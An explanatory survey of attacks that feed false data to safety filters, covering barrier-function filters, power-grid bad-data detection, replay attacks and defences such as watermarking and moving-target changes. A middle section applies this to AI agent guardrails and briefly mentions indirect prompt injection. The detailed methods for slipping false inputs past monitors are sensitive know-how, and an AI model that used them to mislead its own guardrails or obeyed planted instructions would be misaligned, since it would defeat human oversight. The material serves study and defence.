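# Attacks on safety filters through the data they trust

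## What does a safety filter take on trust?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, then passes, changes or blocks it. Engineers have built such filters into fighter aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft. Software developers now put similar components around AI agents, which are programs that use language models to send email, move money or edit files for a user. A filter relies on data, such as an aircraft's position, its rate of descent and the height of the ground ahead. If someone falsifies that data, the filter can pass a dangerous action even though its code and the controller are unchanged. Engineers use the term *false data injection* for replacing true data with false data on its way to the system that uses it.

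The F-16 fighter has a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS computed that a collision was near, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue depended on the filter having correct altitude and attitude data and a correct terrain map.

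### The loop

Most designs share the same loop. A *policy*, which is whatever proposes the actions (a pilot, a control law, a neural network), sends a request to the filter. The filter then sends an action to the system, such as a car. Sensors measure the car, and the policy uses the measurements to make its next request, which the filter uses them to check.

The filter needs the system's *state*, the numbers that describe its condition, such as position and speed, but the sensors provide only noisy or partial readings of it. A program between the sensors and the filter therefore computes a *state estimate*, the best available guess of the true state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program. It uses the equations of motion to predict how the state should change, compares the expected sensor reading with the actual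 one, and adjusts the estimate accordingly. Many systems also raise an alarm when the gap between the two readings grows too large, but a false reading close to the expected one doesn't trigger it.

*Exogenous data* is information that comes from outside both the policy and the filter. Examples include sensor readings, the terrain map in Auto GCAS, weather forecasts, price forecasts and retrieved documents.

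Engineers keep the filter separate from the policy because they can prove more about a small component than about a large one. Commercial aviation requires evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues judge that learned controllers are often too complex for a rigorous proof. With a separate filter, the proof covers only the filter, so it holds for any upstream policy and gets no harder as the policy grows more complex. Engineers can then optimize the policy for performance and test an unproven one on real hardware.

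### Safe states and the barrier

A filter has to account for future states as well as the current one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The *safe set* excludes such states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as a set of allowed states from each of which at least one available course of action keeps the system in the set from then on.

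Checking every possible future at each step would take far too long. A *control barrier function* replaces that search with a test on the current state. It assigns each state x a number h(x), the margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The test limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. Deep inside the safe set, the right-hand side is well below zero, so the system may move toward the edge quickly. At the edge it is zero, so the margin may not shrink. Safety strictly requires the condition only at the edge, by a theorem Nagumo published in 1942. The α term extends the condition to the whole set, because a condition that applies only on an infinitely thin boundary is of little practical use. A function h is a control barrier function only if every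 state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

The filter then makes the smallest change that will do:

choose the available action u closest to the requested action, subject to the barrier condition

A request that already meets the condition goes through unchanged. Other filters switch to a prepared manoeuvre near the edge, as Auto GCAS does with its roll and pull-up. Wang and colleagues note that switching interferes least in principle but can make a machine move erratically if the policy keeps driving it back to the edge. Both kinds of filter calculate from the current state.

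### A car, a wall and a wrong position

Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, use a standard model from control theory, the double integrator, which Hobbs and colleagues picture as a car driving straight at a wall. The state has two numbers. The position x₁ must stay at or below 0, where the wall stands, and x₂ is the speed. The action u is the acceleration, anywhere between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). The margin is

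h = −2x₁ − x₂²

This formula comes from the braking distance. At full braking a car with speed x₂ needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop, and the distance it has left is −x₁. The margin is twice the difference, so it reaches zero when the car can only just stop in time. Its rate of change works out as −2x₂(1 + u). With Arnström and Teixeira's choice of α, which is twice the margin, the filter accepts an action if

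−2x₂(1 + u) ≥ −2h

Suppose the car is truly at −0.5 and moves at speed 1. The margin is 1 − 1 = 0, and the condition becomes −2(1 + u) ≥ 0, which only u = −1 satisfies. The car must brake with full force, which will stop it exactly at the wall.

Now suppose the estimate puts the car at −1.0, with the speed still correct. The computed margin is 2 − 1 = 1, the condition becomes −2(1 + u) ≥ −2, and the filter permits every acceleration from −1 to 0. If the policy requests full acceleration, the filter reduces this to 0, the nearest permitted value, and the car continues at constant speed. After a tenth of a time unit, it is at −0.4 and still needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so a collision is unavoidable.

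The filter starts braking as the estimated position approaches the wall, but too late. If the half-unit error persists and the policy keeps requesting full acceleration, the car hits the wall at about four fifths of its original speed. At that moment the computed margin is still about 0.34, well above zero. The only error in the calculation is the position used as input.

Arnström and Teixeira call this situation *deactivation*. A state estimate deactivates a filter if at least one action passes the test in the estimated state but would fail it in the true state. Their definition covers filters built on barrier functions. Their follow-up, *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), extends it to any filter that picks the closest safe action. Despite the name, a deactivated filter keeps running and may still reject many requests. In the example, it still blocks the car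 from accelerating.

Deactivating the filter leads to a collision only if the policy also requests a dangerous action. A policy that brakes early would stop the car even without the filter. But people install filters because they expect occasional dangerous requests, and in many designs the policy uses the same state estimate as the filter. A false position can then cause the policy to request a dangerous action and the filter to miss it.

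### A conditional guarantee

The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on a correct state estimate. Arnström and Teixeira observe that an attacker cannot make the filtered system unsafe while the estimate is correct. But a control barrier function requires exact knowledge of the true state, which real systems often lack, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. According to van Wijk and colleagues, most work on the method assumes that knowledge anyway.

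Researchers have begun to close this gap for ordinary errors. Nanayakkara and colleagues tighten the barrier condition so that the system stays within the original safe set when errors are small, and within a somewhat larger set when they are bigger. Calculating the size of that larger set requires a limit on the error. The guarantee of van Wijk and colleagues likewise assumes that measurement noise stays below a known limit. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) also assumes that the filter has only an estimate of the state and must still satisfy the condition. These limits describe sensor errors that occur without interference, and an attacker who chooses the readings need not stay within them.

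### Four places where a safeguard can fail

It helps to separate false data from other causes of failure, because the remedies differ.

- **The policy** may propose something dangerous. This is the failure that the filter exists to catch, and the student pilot's dive is an example.
- **The rules or the code** of the filter may be wrong. A barrier function may rest on equations of motion that the real vehicle does not follow, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large mismatch of this kind voids the guarantee.
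- **The settings** may not suit the task, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found when filters on humanoid robots failed to prevent collisions although the sensor data were honest.
- **The data** may be false while the rules, the code and the settings are all in order.

Attacks through trusted data belong to the last group. An engineer who inspected the filter's formula, program and constants after the crash at the wall would find no fault in them. The evidence is the difference between the car's actual position and its estimated position, and the filter had no second source for the car's position.

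Designers of filters have long known that inputs can be faulty. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that look for a missing signal from a component or a value outside its reasonable range. Such checks suit broken equipment, which tends to send nothing or nonsense. They do little to catch a false value within the reasonable range, such as a position of −1.0 for a car approaching a wall.

### The same loop around an AI agent

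An AI agent runs in the same kind of loop. Its policy is a language model, and its actions are tool calls, which are requests to other programs to send a message, buy an item or delete a file. It learns about the world from *tool output*, which is whatever comes back when it reads a file, opens a page or calls a program.

| Part of the loop | Car approaching a wall | AI agent with access to money and email |
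|---|---|---|
| Policy | Driver or autopilot | Language model |
| Proposed action | An acceleration | A payment, a message, a command |
| True state | Position and speed | Balances, permissions, who the recipient really is |
| Exogenous data | Sensor readings | Documents, web pages, tool outputs |
| Filter | Barrier condition | Rule checker or second model |
| Intervention | Braking | Blocking or replacing the action |

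In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) take the likeness literally and define an agent's guardrail by the same three parts as a safety filter in control theory: a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe one, and a rule for when to intervene. In one of their examples, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The difference between the balance and that cost corresponds to the distance to the wall.

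The agent learns the balance only through text, such as the HTML of a web page, and forms an internal representation of the world from that text. Pandya and colleagues define the agent's safe set over this representation. For simplicity, they treat each representation as one state of the world, though they acknowledge that it may fit several. The guardrail therefore evaluates safety in the world as the text describes it. If a page overstates the balance, a purchase can look affordable and still leave the user without enough money, much as coasting looked safe from a position of −1.0.

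Some safeguards of this type screen the text that enters or leaves the model. *AgentWall* (2026) instead intercepts tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the user's computer. It sits between the model and the computer, much as the filter sits between the autopilot and the brakes, but this placement does not determine what information the check relies on.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not send personal data to anyone outside an approved list, it must not pay any recipient more than a fixed total per day, and it must send nothing once the user has revoked access. The first rule needs a correct list and a *judge*, a program that decides, with some errors, whether a message contains personal data. The second needs the correct date, which Ray specifies comes from a trusted clock.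 The rule keeps a separate count for each recipient and each day, so a false date would start a new count at zero and allow payments above the daily limit, even with the rule working as written.

Ray also proves that, for a single decision based on given information, there is a best possible trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. No rule, combination of judges or extra layer that uses the same information can improve on this trade-off, so a safeguard that has reached it can improve only with better information.

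Unlike sensor readings, documents and web pages can contain instructions as well as facts. An agent may follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a page, which is the basis of indirect prompt injection. But the facts alone can cause trouble, as the clock example shows.

### Silence and false alarms

False data can make a filter err in either direction. If the estimate places the system deeper inside the safe set than it really is, the filter may fail to act when it should. A safeguard's *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. If the estimate places the system too close to the edge, the filter may act unnecessarily. This happens in the braking example if the two positions are swapped. The car is truly at −1.0 but the estimate puts it at −0.5, so the filter imposes full braking on a car that could safely coast.

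The acceptable balance between false alarms and misses depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door with a fighter aircraft. A door that fails to detect a person can injure them, whereas one that reopens unnecessarily only delays people by a few seconds, so designers accept false alarms to keep misses rare. For agents, Ray notes that a gate can meet a limit on missed violations by blocking every action, but the assistant then does nothing for the user.

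An unneeded intervention in an aircraft can cause an accident. The designers of Auto GCAS had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They therefore ranked doing no harm as the first requirement, not interfering as the second, and preventing collisions as the third. They also gave pilots a switch to turn the system off, which helped win the pilots' trust.

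Because of that switch, false alarms can have a lasting effect. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when there is no risk of collision, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lack its protection when a real collision threatened.

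## How can false measurements pass the check meant to catch them?

In the car example, the filter missed the position error because it had nothing to compare the position with. The control room of an electricity grid, by contrast, receives many more readings than it needs to work out the condition of the grid, so it can compare them with each other. Engineers have published methods for finding bad readings this way since at least 1970. These methods suit broken meters, but they can fail when false readings agree with one another.

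The state of a grid is the voltage at each *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Meters send power flow and voltage readings to the control room, where a program called the state estimator combines them into one estimate of the state. Other programs use this estimate to calculate which lines would overload if a component failed and how much each power station should generate. Together, these programs act as the grid's safety filter because they rule out generating plans that would overload a line.

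### How a control room tests its readings

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the standard method. They use a simplified description of the grid, the DC power flow model. In it the state consists of one number per bus, the voltage angle, and the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The readings then follow a linear equation:

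z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table with one row per meter, and each row gives the reading its meter would show in any state. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine the entries of H. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so m is larger than n.

Because of the meter errors, no state fits all the readings exactly. The estimator therefore uses least squares, picking the state x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings z and the predicted readings Hx̂, with more weight on accurate meters. The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are the residual. Bad-data detection, the grid's anomaly detector, raises an alarm if the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

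The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operators will accept. If no one has tampered with the measurements and the meter errors are normally distributed, the squared residual, scaled by the accuracy of each meter, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can then choose a threshold that untampered data would exceed, for example, 5% of the time.

### Three meters and two unknowns

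Suppose three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle. Engineers set the angle at one bus to zero as a reference, which leaves two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂. The meters on the lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in suitable units. Let the true readings be 10, 4 and 6, and ignore noise. Two meters would be enough to find the state. The third provides a check, because the first reading minus the second must equal the third.

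Someone now changes the second reading from 4 to 7. The readings 10, 7 and 6 fit no possible state, since 10 − 7 is 3, not 6. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly, giving x₁ = 11 and x₂ = 6, for which the meters should read 11, 6 and 5. Each actual reading differs from its predicted value by 1, so the residual has length √3, about 1.73. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the alarm goes off. The alarm doesn't show which reading is false, because all three differ by the same amount.

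If the third reading also changes, from 6 to 3, the alarm does not go off. Accurate meters would show the same readings of 10, 7 and 3 if x₂ were 7, so the estimator returns x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 7 with a residual of zero. The error in x₂ is now 3, larger than the error of 2 that set off the alarm.

### The same blind spot in any linear grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter first presented the general result in 2009. Write a for the amounts that an attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of errors c, the false readings look like honest readings from the state x + c. The estimator duly returns x̂ + c, and the new residual is

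(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The false data therefore pass whenever the original data would have passed, however large c is. In the triangle, c is (0, 3) and a is (0, 3, −3). Power engineers already had methods for several bad readings that interact, but those methods used the same residual to decide whether anything was wrong, so they shared the weakness.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the necessary readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter ran simulations on five IEEE test systems, standard model grids with 9 to 300 buses, to find out how many readings that requires. Altering four meters was enough to introduce some undetected error in every system, including the 300-bus system, which has 1,122 meters. The number is so small because H consists mostly of zeros, as most parts of a grid are not directly connected. Introducing a chosen error in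 one chosen variable took more meters, at most 27 in the 300-bus system. Introducing chosen errors in ten variables at once, while leaving all the others correct, took between 55 and 140.

Those figures describe an attacker who can choose which meters to control. To model an attacker limited to whatever meters are accessible, the researchers picked sets of meters at random. Controlling 30% of the meters gave about a 60% chance of success in the 300-bus system and about 10% in the 118-bus system. Such an attacker would need between 30% and 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success. The paper also covers false data that fit the equations only approximately. These data add to the residual, but they can still pass if the addition stays within the margin the threshold leaves for ordinary measurement noise.

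Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that the test's protection comes from the grid's loops. They consider the DC model with a meter on every line. Around any closed loop, the power flows must add up to zero once each is multiplied by its line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The triangle has one loop, and its equation is the check that 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. Li and colleagues prove that false data pass the test exactly when they satisfy all the loop equations. The 118-bus system has 186 lines but only 69 independent loops, so 69 equations constrain 186 readings. A line that belongs to no loop appears in none of these equations, so under this model a false reading from its meter always passes.

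### Protected meters

The defender can use the same algebra to choose which meters to secure. If nobody can alter the third meter in the triangle, a stealthy change must leave x₁ − x₂ as it is. This protects the difference between the two angles but not the angles themselves, because the readings 13, 7 and 6 also give a residual of zero, with both angles wrong by 3.

Securing a second meter prevents this attack. Any two of the three meters determine both x₁ and x₂, so an attacker who cannot change those two readings cannot shift either angle without leaving a residual. In general, the secured meters must determine the whole state by themselves, which takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns. For the 300-bus system, that means about 300 of the 1,122 meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter credit Bobba and colleagues with a lower bound of this kind, and prove that an attacker who controls more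 than m − n meters can always find false data that pass the check. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so controlling any two meters is enough.

A utility that cannot secure enough meters to prevent an attack can still make one harder. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) score each meter by the smallest number of readings an attacker would have to change together to falsify that meter's reading without raising an alarm. Adding or securing sensors raises the scores, and the team found that choosing those sensors well made stealthy attacks much harder.

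A phasor measurement unit is one kind of extra sensor. It measures the voltage angle at a bus directly and stamps each reading with a precise common time, so the control room can compare angles from distant places. Engineers have used these units to add redundancy where no other reading could confirm a conventional meter's. But a phasor unit only adds another row to H, so consistent false data remain possible if an attacker can alter its reading along with the others. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of the networks that carry these readings, lists false data injection among the attacks those networks face.

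### Realistic, nonlinear grids

Real power flows don't follow the linear model exactly. In the full AC model, flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of the angle differences, so the effect of changing one angle varies with the state of the whole grid. False data that fit the linear equations fit the AC equations only approximately, leaving a residual that grows with the size of the error. Liu, Ning and Reiter therefore expected that attacks based on the linear model might have limited impact on large grids.

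Teixeira and colleagues tested false measurements on control-room software of the kind utilities use, which had a nonlinear estimator. The model network had 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 lines. False data calculated from a linear model passed without an alarm even when the changes were very large, which somewhat surprised the authors. They studied only a few cases on a small network.

The blind spot also exists in the AC model. If h(x) is the set of readings that the full equations predict in state x, then readings equal to h(x + c) plus ordinary noise are what uncompromised meters would send if the state were x + c, so no consistency test can distinguish the two cases. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) starts from this limitation and looks for other signs of an attack. Nonlinearity changes what the attacker needs to know.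 According to the review of wide-area measurement, an attacker who knows the operators' current state estimate can still evade the test, but obtaining that estimate is difficult in practice.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the problem geometrically. All the readings that some state of the grid could produce form a curved surface within the much larger space of conceivable readings. The residual measures how far the received readings lie from that surface, but not where on the surface they should be.

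Xiao and Weng then asked whether an attacker could stay near the surface without a model of the particular grid. They trained a neural network on simulated past readings from six test systems of 14 to 200 buses, using real demand data from a Pittsburgh utility, and built the general form of the AC equations into it. The residual test let through between 92.4% and 97.0% of the resulting false data, depending on the size of the change. Its threshold was set to accept 95% of honest data, so it accepted false data about as often as honest data. A second detector, trained to recognize normal readings, let through slightly more. The success rate fell when the network had fewer past readings to learn from. It also fell when the attacker could alter fewer meters, slowly at first and then sharply below a critical number. Xiao and Weng did not simulate what operators would do with the false estimates,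 so these results cover only detection.

### What an attacker has to know and control

Liu, Ning and Reiter were themselves the first to list the practical obstacles. A grid's configuration changes often because of daily maintenance and unplanned outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in physically protected substations. Experienced operators take part in decisions and may notice that something is wrong. In their 2009 technical report, the researchers warned of possible "catastrophic impacts", but in the journal version they wrote that the consequences need more research.

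Later work has weakened the first obstacle, the need for complete knowledge of the grid. Li and colleagues show that, in the linear model, an attacker can succeed knowing only which lines form loops and how the reactances within each connected group of loops compare. They also reconstructed this information from past readings alone. On the 118-bus system, their reconstruction matched the true structure to more than 99% with measurement noise of up to about 6%, and to about 91% at 10% noise.

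For the AC model, Li and colleagues could recover the structure only when they also supplied the grid's layout, and they call recovery from readings alone an open problem. This is consistent with Xiao and Weng's result, because their network learned to produce some false data that usually pass, while Li and colleagues seek all the false data that could pass.

Gaining access to many meters may also be easier than it appears from the numbers, because their readings travel together. *Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) names three places where an attacker could change the readings: the field units that collect them in a substation, the communication network, and the central server that receives them all. It adds that common industrial protocols often lacked adequate security features when they were published. Teixeira and colleagues likewise describe large numbers of measurements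 travelling over unencrypted channels in 2010. An intruder at one of these points could alter dozens of readings without visiting a meter. The intruder would still have to break into a guarded network, and the sharp drop that Xiao and Weng found with few meters suggests that access remains the main barrier.

### From a wrong estimate to an overloaded line

A more basic objection is that false measurements don't damage anything just by passing the test. Large grids follow the *N-1* rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading another. Control-room software simulates each possible loss and chooses the cheapest generating plan that would survive all of them, so lines usually carry much less than their limit.

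Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested published attacks on an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. Earlier studies had used a simplified version of how operators choose the generating plan, in which false data could trick them into overloading a line. One of the new tests targeted a transformer that carried 77% of its limit at peak demand. The simplified version predicted an overload, but under the full procedure with the N-1 rule, the actual flow through the transformer did not change, because the false loads affected none of the limits that shaped the plan. The researchers saw similar results on the five most heavily loaded branches.

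Chu and colleagues then assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the control room's software, settings and data. Even this attacker could not overload a line in normal operation. At most, the attack produced a plan under which a line would overload after another component failed. The attack also required control over a large share of the measurements, and they conclude that the attacker would have to cause the failure physically. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), which simulated a complete control room, reached the same result.

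This is strong evidence against the idea that a few false readings can black out a well-run grid, but it is less reassuring about the N-1 check. That check exists because components can fail without an attack, and in these simulations it approved plans that it would have rejected given the true loads. The car's filter failed in the same way when it let the car coast towards the wall, although on a grid a second event has to happen before there is harm. Operators can also compare the estimated loads with the forecast, but someone could falsify the forecast too.

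No such attack on the state estimator of a working grid appears to have been publicly documented. Xiao and Weng support their claim that the threat is realistic with two incidents: Stuxnet, which struck Iranian centrifuges, and Triton, malware aimed at the safety controllers of an industrial plant. Chu and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, in which intruders switched off power remotely. None of the three involved false measurements that deceived a grid's residual test. A stealthy attack would by definition raise no alarm, so attempts without visible effects could have gone unreported. An attack that damaged equipment or cut power to customers would probably have led to an investigation.

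### Recordings, and readings over time

Bad-data detection checks one set of readings at a time. Estimators that use equations of motion rule out more false readings because the readings must also be consistent over time. For instance, a car's reported position cannot jump and must be consistent with its reported speed.

In a replay attack, someone records the sensors while the system runs normally, then plays the recording back while interfering with the system. The recorded readings are genuine, so they have the right pattern over time, and the attacker doesn't need to know the system's equations. In a talk at the *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this with intruders who play back old footage on a security camera.

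Whether the residual reveals a replay depends on how the estimator and controller respond to the recorded measurements. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), if their calculations converge to those made during the recording, the residual returns to its normal level and the detector is "completely useless". If the calculations diverge from the earlier ones, the residual grows without limit and sets off the alarm.

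The defence against replayed recordings is to add a small random signal, called a watermark, to the controller's commands. Live readings contain the system's response to that signal, which is missing from a recording made earlier. Adding the signal makes the system perform less well. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) work out how to maximise the probability of detection for a given loss of performance.

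Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove what any such monitor can achieve in principle. They assume a linear system and an attacker who knows its equations and its exact state at every moment. An attack is undetectable if some normal run of the system would have produced the same readings. From this definition they derive limits for three kinds of monitor:

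- **Static monitors**, such as bad-data detection, check one set of readings at a time. They cannot detect any attack that changes only the physical system, because honest readings of an abnormal state are still consistent with each other.
- **Dynamic monitors** also use the equations of motion. An attack escapes them only if it produces motions that leave no trace in the readings, known as zero dynamics. This is much harder for the attacker, and *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) adds that a dynamic monitor may even need fewer measurements than a static one.
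- **Active monitors** inject test signals such as a watermark. Against the worst possible attack they do no better than dynamic monitors.

The success of watermarks against replay is consistent with the result for test signals. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to everything else in the readings. A replay replaces the live readings, so the response goes missing. An attacker who instead adds a false amount to the live readings leaves the response in place. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that replay is not the worst case. Their theorems show limits on what any monitor can guarantee against an all-knowing attacker, and real attackers know less.

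*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives an exact condition for when an attacker with access to only some of the sensors can make a system unstable without triggering an alarm. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe the attack as hiding an unstable motion, which grows by itself unless the controller counteracts it, like the fall of a stick balanced on a hand. If the false readings conceal the motion, the controller doesn't correct it. A sensor that shows the motion and that the attacker cannot alter would prevent this.

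### Making the attacker's knowledge out of date

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive monitors can fail against attackers who know the system's equations, and argue that defenders should change the system. Power grid operators can do this by switching lines or adjusting their electrical properties from time to time, a method known as moving-target defence. False data that fitted the old equations may then not fit the new ones.

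Suppose the operators double the reactance of the third line in the triangle. The power on that line is now half of x₁ − x₂, so in untampered readings the first minus the second must now equal twice the third. If an attacker who doesn't know about the change again adds 3 to the second reading and subtracts 3 from the third, the residual is about 1.22, which is above the threshold of 1 and sets off the alarm.

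Li and colleagues prove that the defence works only if it changes which lines form loops or the relative reactances of the lines within a loop. If the operators doubled the reactance of all three lines, for example, the loop equation would stay the same and the old false data would still pass. Changing a line outside every loop does not help either. The defence also depends on secrecy, because an attacker who learns the new values can adapt.

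Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, noticed that attacks using neural networks can leave a trace, because the false readings often fit the grid's equations too well. Real meter readings contain random errors. A network trained to reproduce past readings learns their regular pattern but cannot predict these errors, so it tends to leave them out. The residual is then abnormally small, and the false readings pass the usual test, which checks only for large residuals.

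Liu, Wu and Liu propose an alarm for residuals that are either too large or too small. On AC models with 14 and 118 buses, it detected up to 99% of the false data from three published methods, while the usual test detected at most 5% at a similar rate of false alarms. The change needs no new equipment or examples of attacks. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the second threshold and adjust to it. The new alarm also does not help against the original 2009 attack, which adds false amounts to live readings and so leaves both the measurement noise and the residual unchanged.

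## What happens when a safety filter is fed false sensor data?

In the braking example, the car's estimated position was wrong by half a unit from the start. A sudden jump of that size would set off most anomaly detectors. Arnström and Teixeira (2024) asked whether an attacker could instead build up a dangerous error gradually without triggering an alarm, and in simulation their attack worked. Their paper appears to be the first to target the safety filter itself with false data.

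### Small errors that add up

The attacker in the paper replaces sensor readings before they reach the state estimator. Each false reading is close enough to the expected one to avoid an alarm, but the estimator still adjusts its estimate slightly towards it, as it would for any reading. If the false readings keep placing the car a little further from the wall than expected, the estimate drifts towards the middle of the safe set. The filter then calculates a larger margin than the car has and accepts actions that it should block.

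Genuine readings would correct this drift, because they would differ from the expected values and pull the estimate back. An attacker who replaces all the readings removes that correction. The estimator also calculates each expected reading from its own estimate, so as the estimate drifts, the range of readings that pass the test drifts too. Eventually a reading can be far from the true value but close enough to the expected one to pass.

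### The simulated car

Arnström and Teixeira tested this on the double integrator, the car and wall described earlier. The car starts at rest at −1.75, the wall is at 0, and the policy requests full acceleration throughout a three-second run. The alarm threshold is 0.001. They note in the paper's conference version that the car never leaves the safe set without an attack.

When the attacker falsified both position and speed readings throughout the run, the estimated state stayed inside the safe set while the true state left it and the car passed the wall. The residual never exceeded the threshold. When the car had only a position sensor, it took longer to leave the safe set because the attacker could falsify only position. The filter kept working when the errors were the same size but in random directions.

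The direction of the errors matters more here than their size because errors in one direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel. A thousand equal steps along a line end 1,000 steps from the start if they all go the same way, but typically only about 32 steps away if each goes left or right at random. The estimator in the experiment weights its sensors heavily, so a residual held at 0.001 moves the estimate by about 0.03 units per second. Over the run, that adds up to almost 0.1 units, nearly a hundred times the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would slow the drift but not stop it.

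The type of system matters too. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an attacker controls all the sensors of a linear system, the estimation error stays within a fixed limit only if the system is stable by itself. A stable system settles after a disturbance, so old errors fade. The simulated car isn't stable in this sense, because nothing brings it back to a particular position and any error in its speed keeps adding to the error in its position, which makes it especially easy to mislead.

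### What the attacker has to know

The 2024 attack requires a lot of access. The attacker must be able to rewrite the measurements freely and must know how the measurements depend on the state, how strongly the estimator responds to them, and what threshold triggers the alarm. The attacker must also know the current state estimate and be able to calculate the filter's margin for it.

Getting the current estimate may be the hardest part. An intruder could read it directly or run an identical copy of the estimator, but the copy would need the equations of motion and the correct starting state. Stafström and colleagues concede that this may look like a strong assumption, but cite earlier work showing that an attacker who knows the model and can read the measurements can work out the estimate.

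Arnström and Teixeira relaxed several of these requirements in a follow-up presented at a conference in June 2025. The attacker no longer needs to know the equations of motion, the safe set or the estimator's settings in advance, but must still read and rewrite the measurements. The attacker must also see the commands and the estimator's predicted readings. These predictions are internal to the control system, so access to the sensors alone may not be enough.

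The follow-up used a simulated inverted pendulum, a one-metre rod with a two-kilogram weight that a motor balances upright. The filter was supposed to keep the rod within 0.25 radians of vertical, about 14 degrees. The false data began after one second. The true state then left the safe set while the estimate stayed inside it, and the residuals were no larger than ordinary measurement noise.

### Only half of an accident

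Deactivating the filter causes an accident only if a dangerous command also arrives. Arnström and Teixeira therefore call deactivation the first step of a two-step attack, and the second is to change the requested action. In the car experiment, they supplied the second step themselves by having the policy request full acceleration towards the wall.

Outside a simulation, the dangerous command could come from a faulty policy or from tampering. In *Safety Filters Against Actuator Attacks*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who changes commands before they reach the actuators, the parts of a machine that carry them out. They propose placing filters directly in front of the actuators.

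The pendulum experiment suggests that unsafe commands can also come from an ordinary controller working from a false estimate. Nobody tampered with the commands in that experiment, and the controller was designed to keep the rod upright. It needed the rod's speed, which no sensor measured, so it presumably relied on the same estimator as the filter. If the estimate shows the rod closer to vertical than it is, the controller pushes too weakly and the rod tips further.

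This makes the pendulum result more realistic but harder to interpret. A misled controller might have let the rod tip over even without a filter, so the experiment does not show how much deactivating the filter contributed to the failure. The car experiment isolates the filter's effect better, because the policy requested full acceleration regardless of the estimate.

### A detector that checks direction

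The usual anomaly detector measures only the size of the residual. The attack depends on the residual's direction, so Arnström and Teixeira propose a second detector that measures direction.

At each moment, this detector works out how the latest residual changes the state estimate and whether that change makes the computed margin larger or smaller. It scores the effect from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the residual increases the margin as much as any residual within the alarm threshold could. A score of 0 means it has no effect, and a negative score means it makes the car look less safe. Random sensor noise should produce positive and negative scores that roughly cancel over time.

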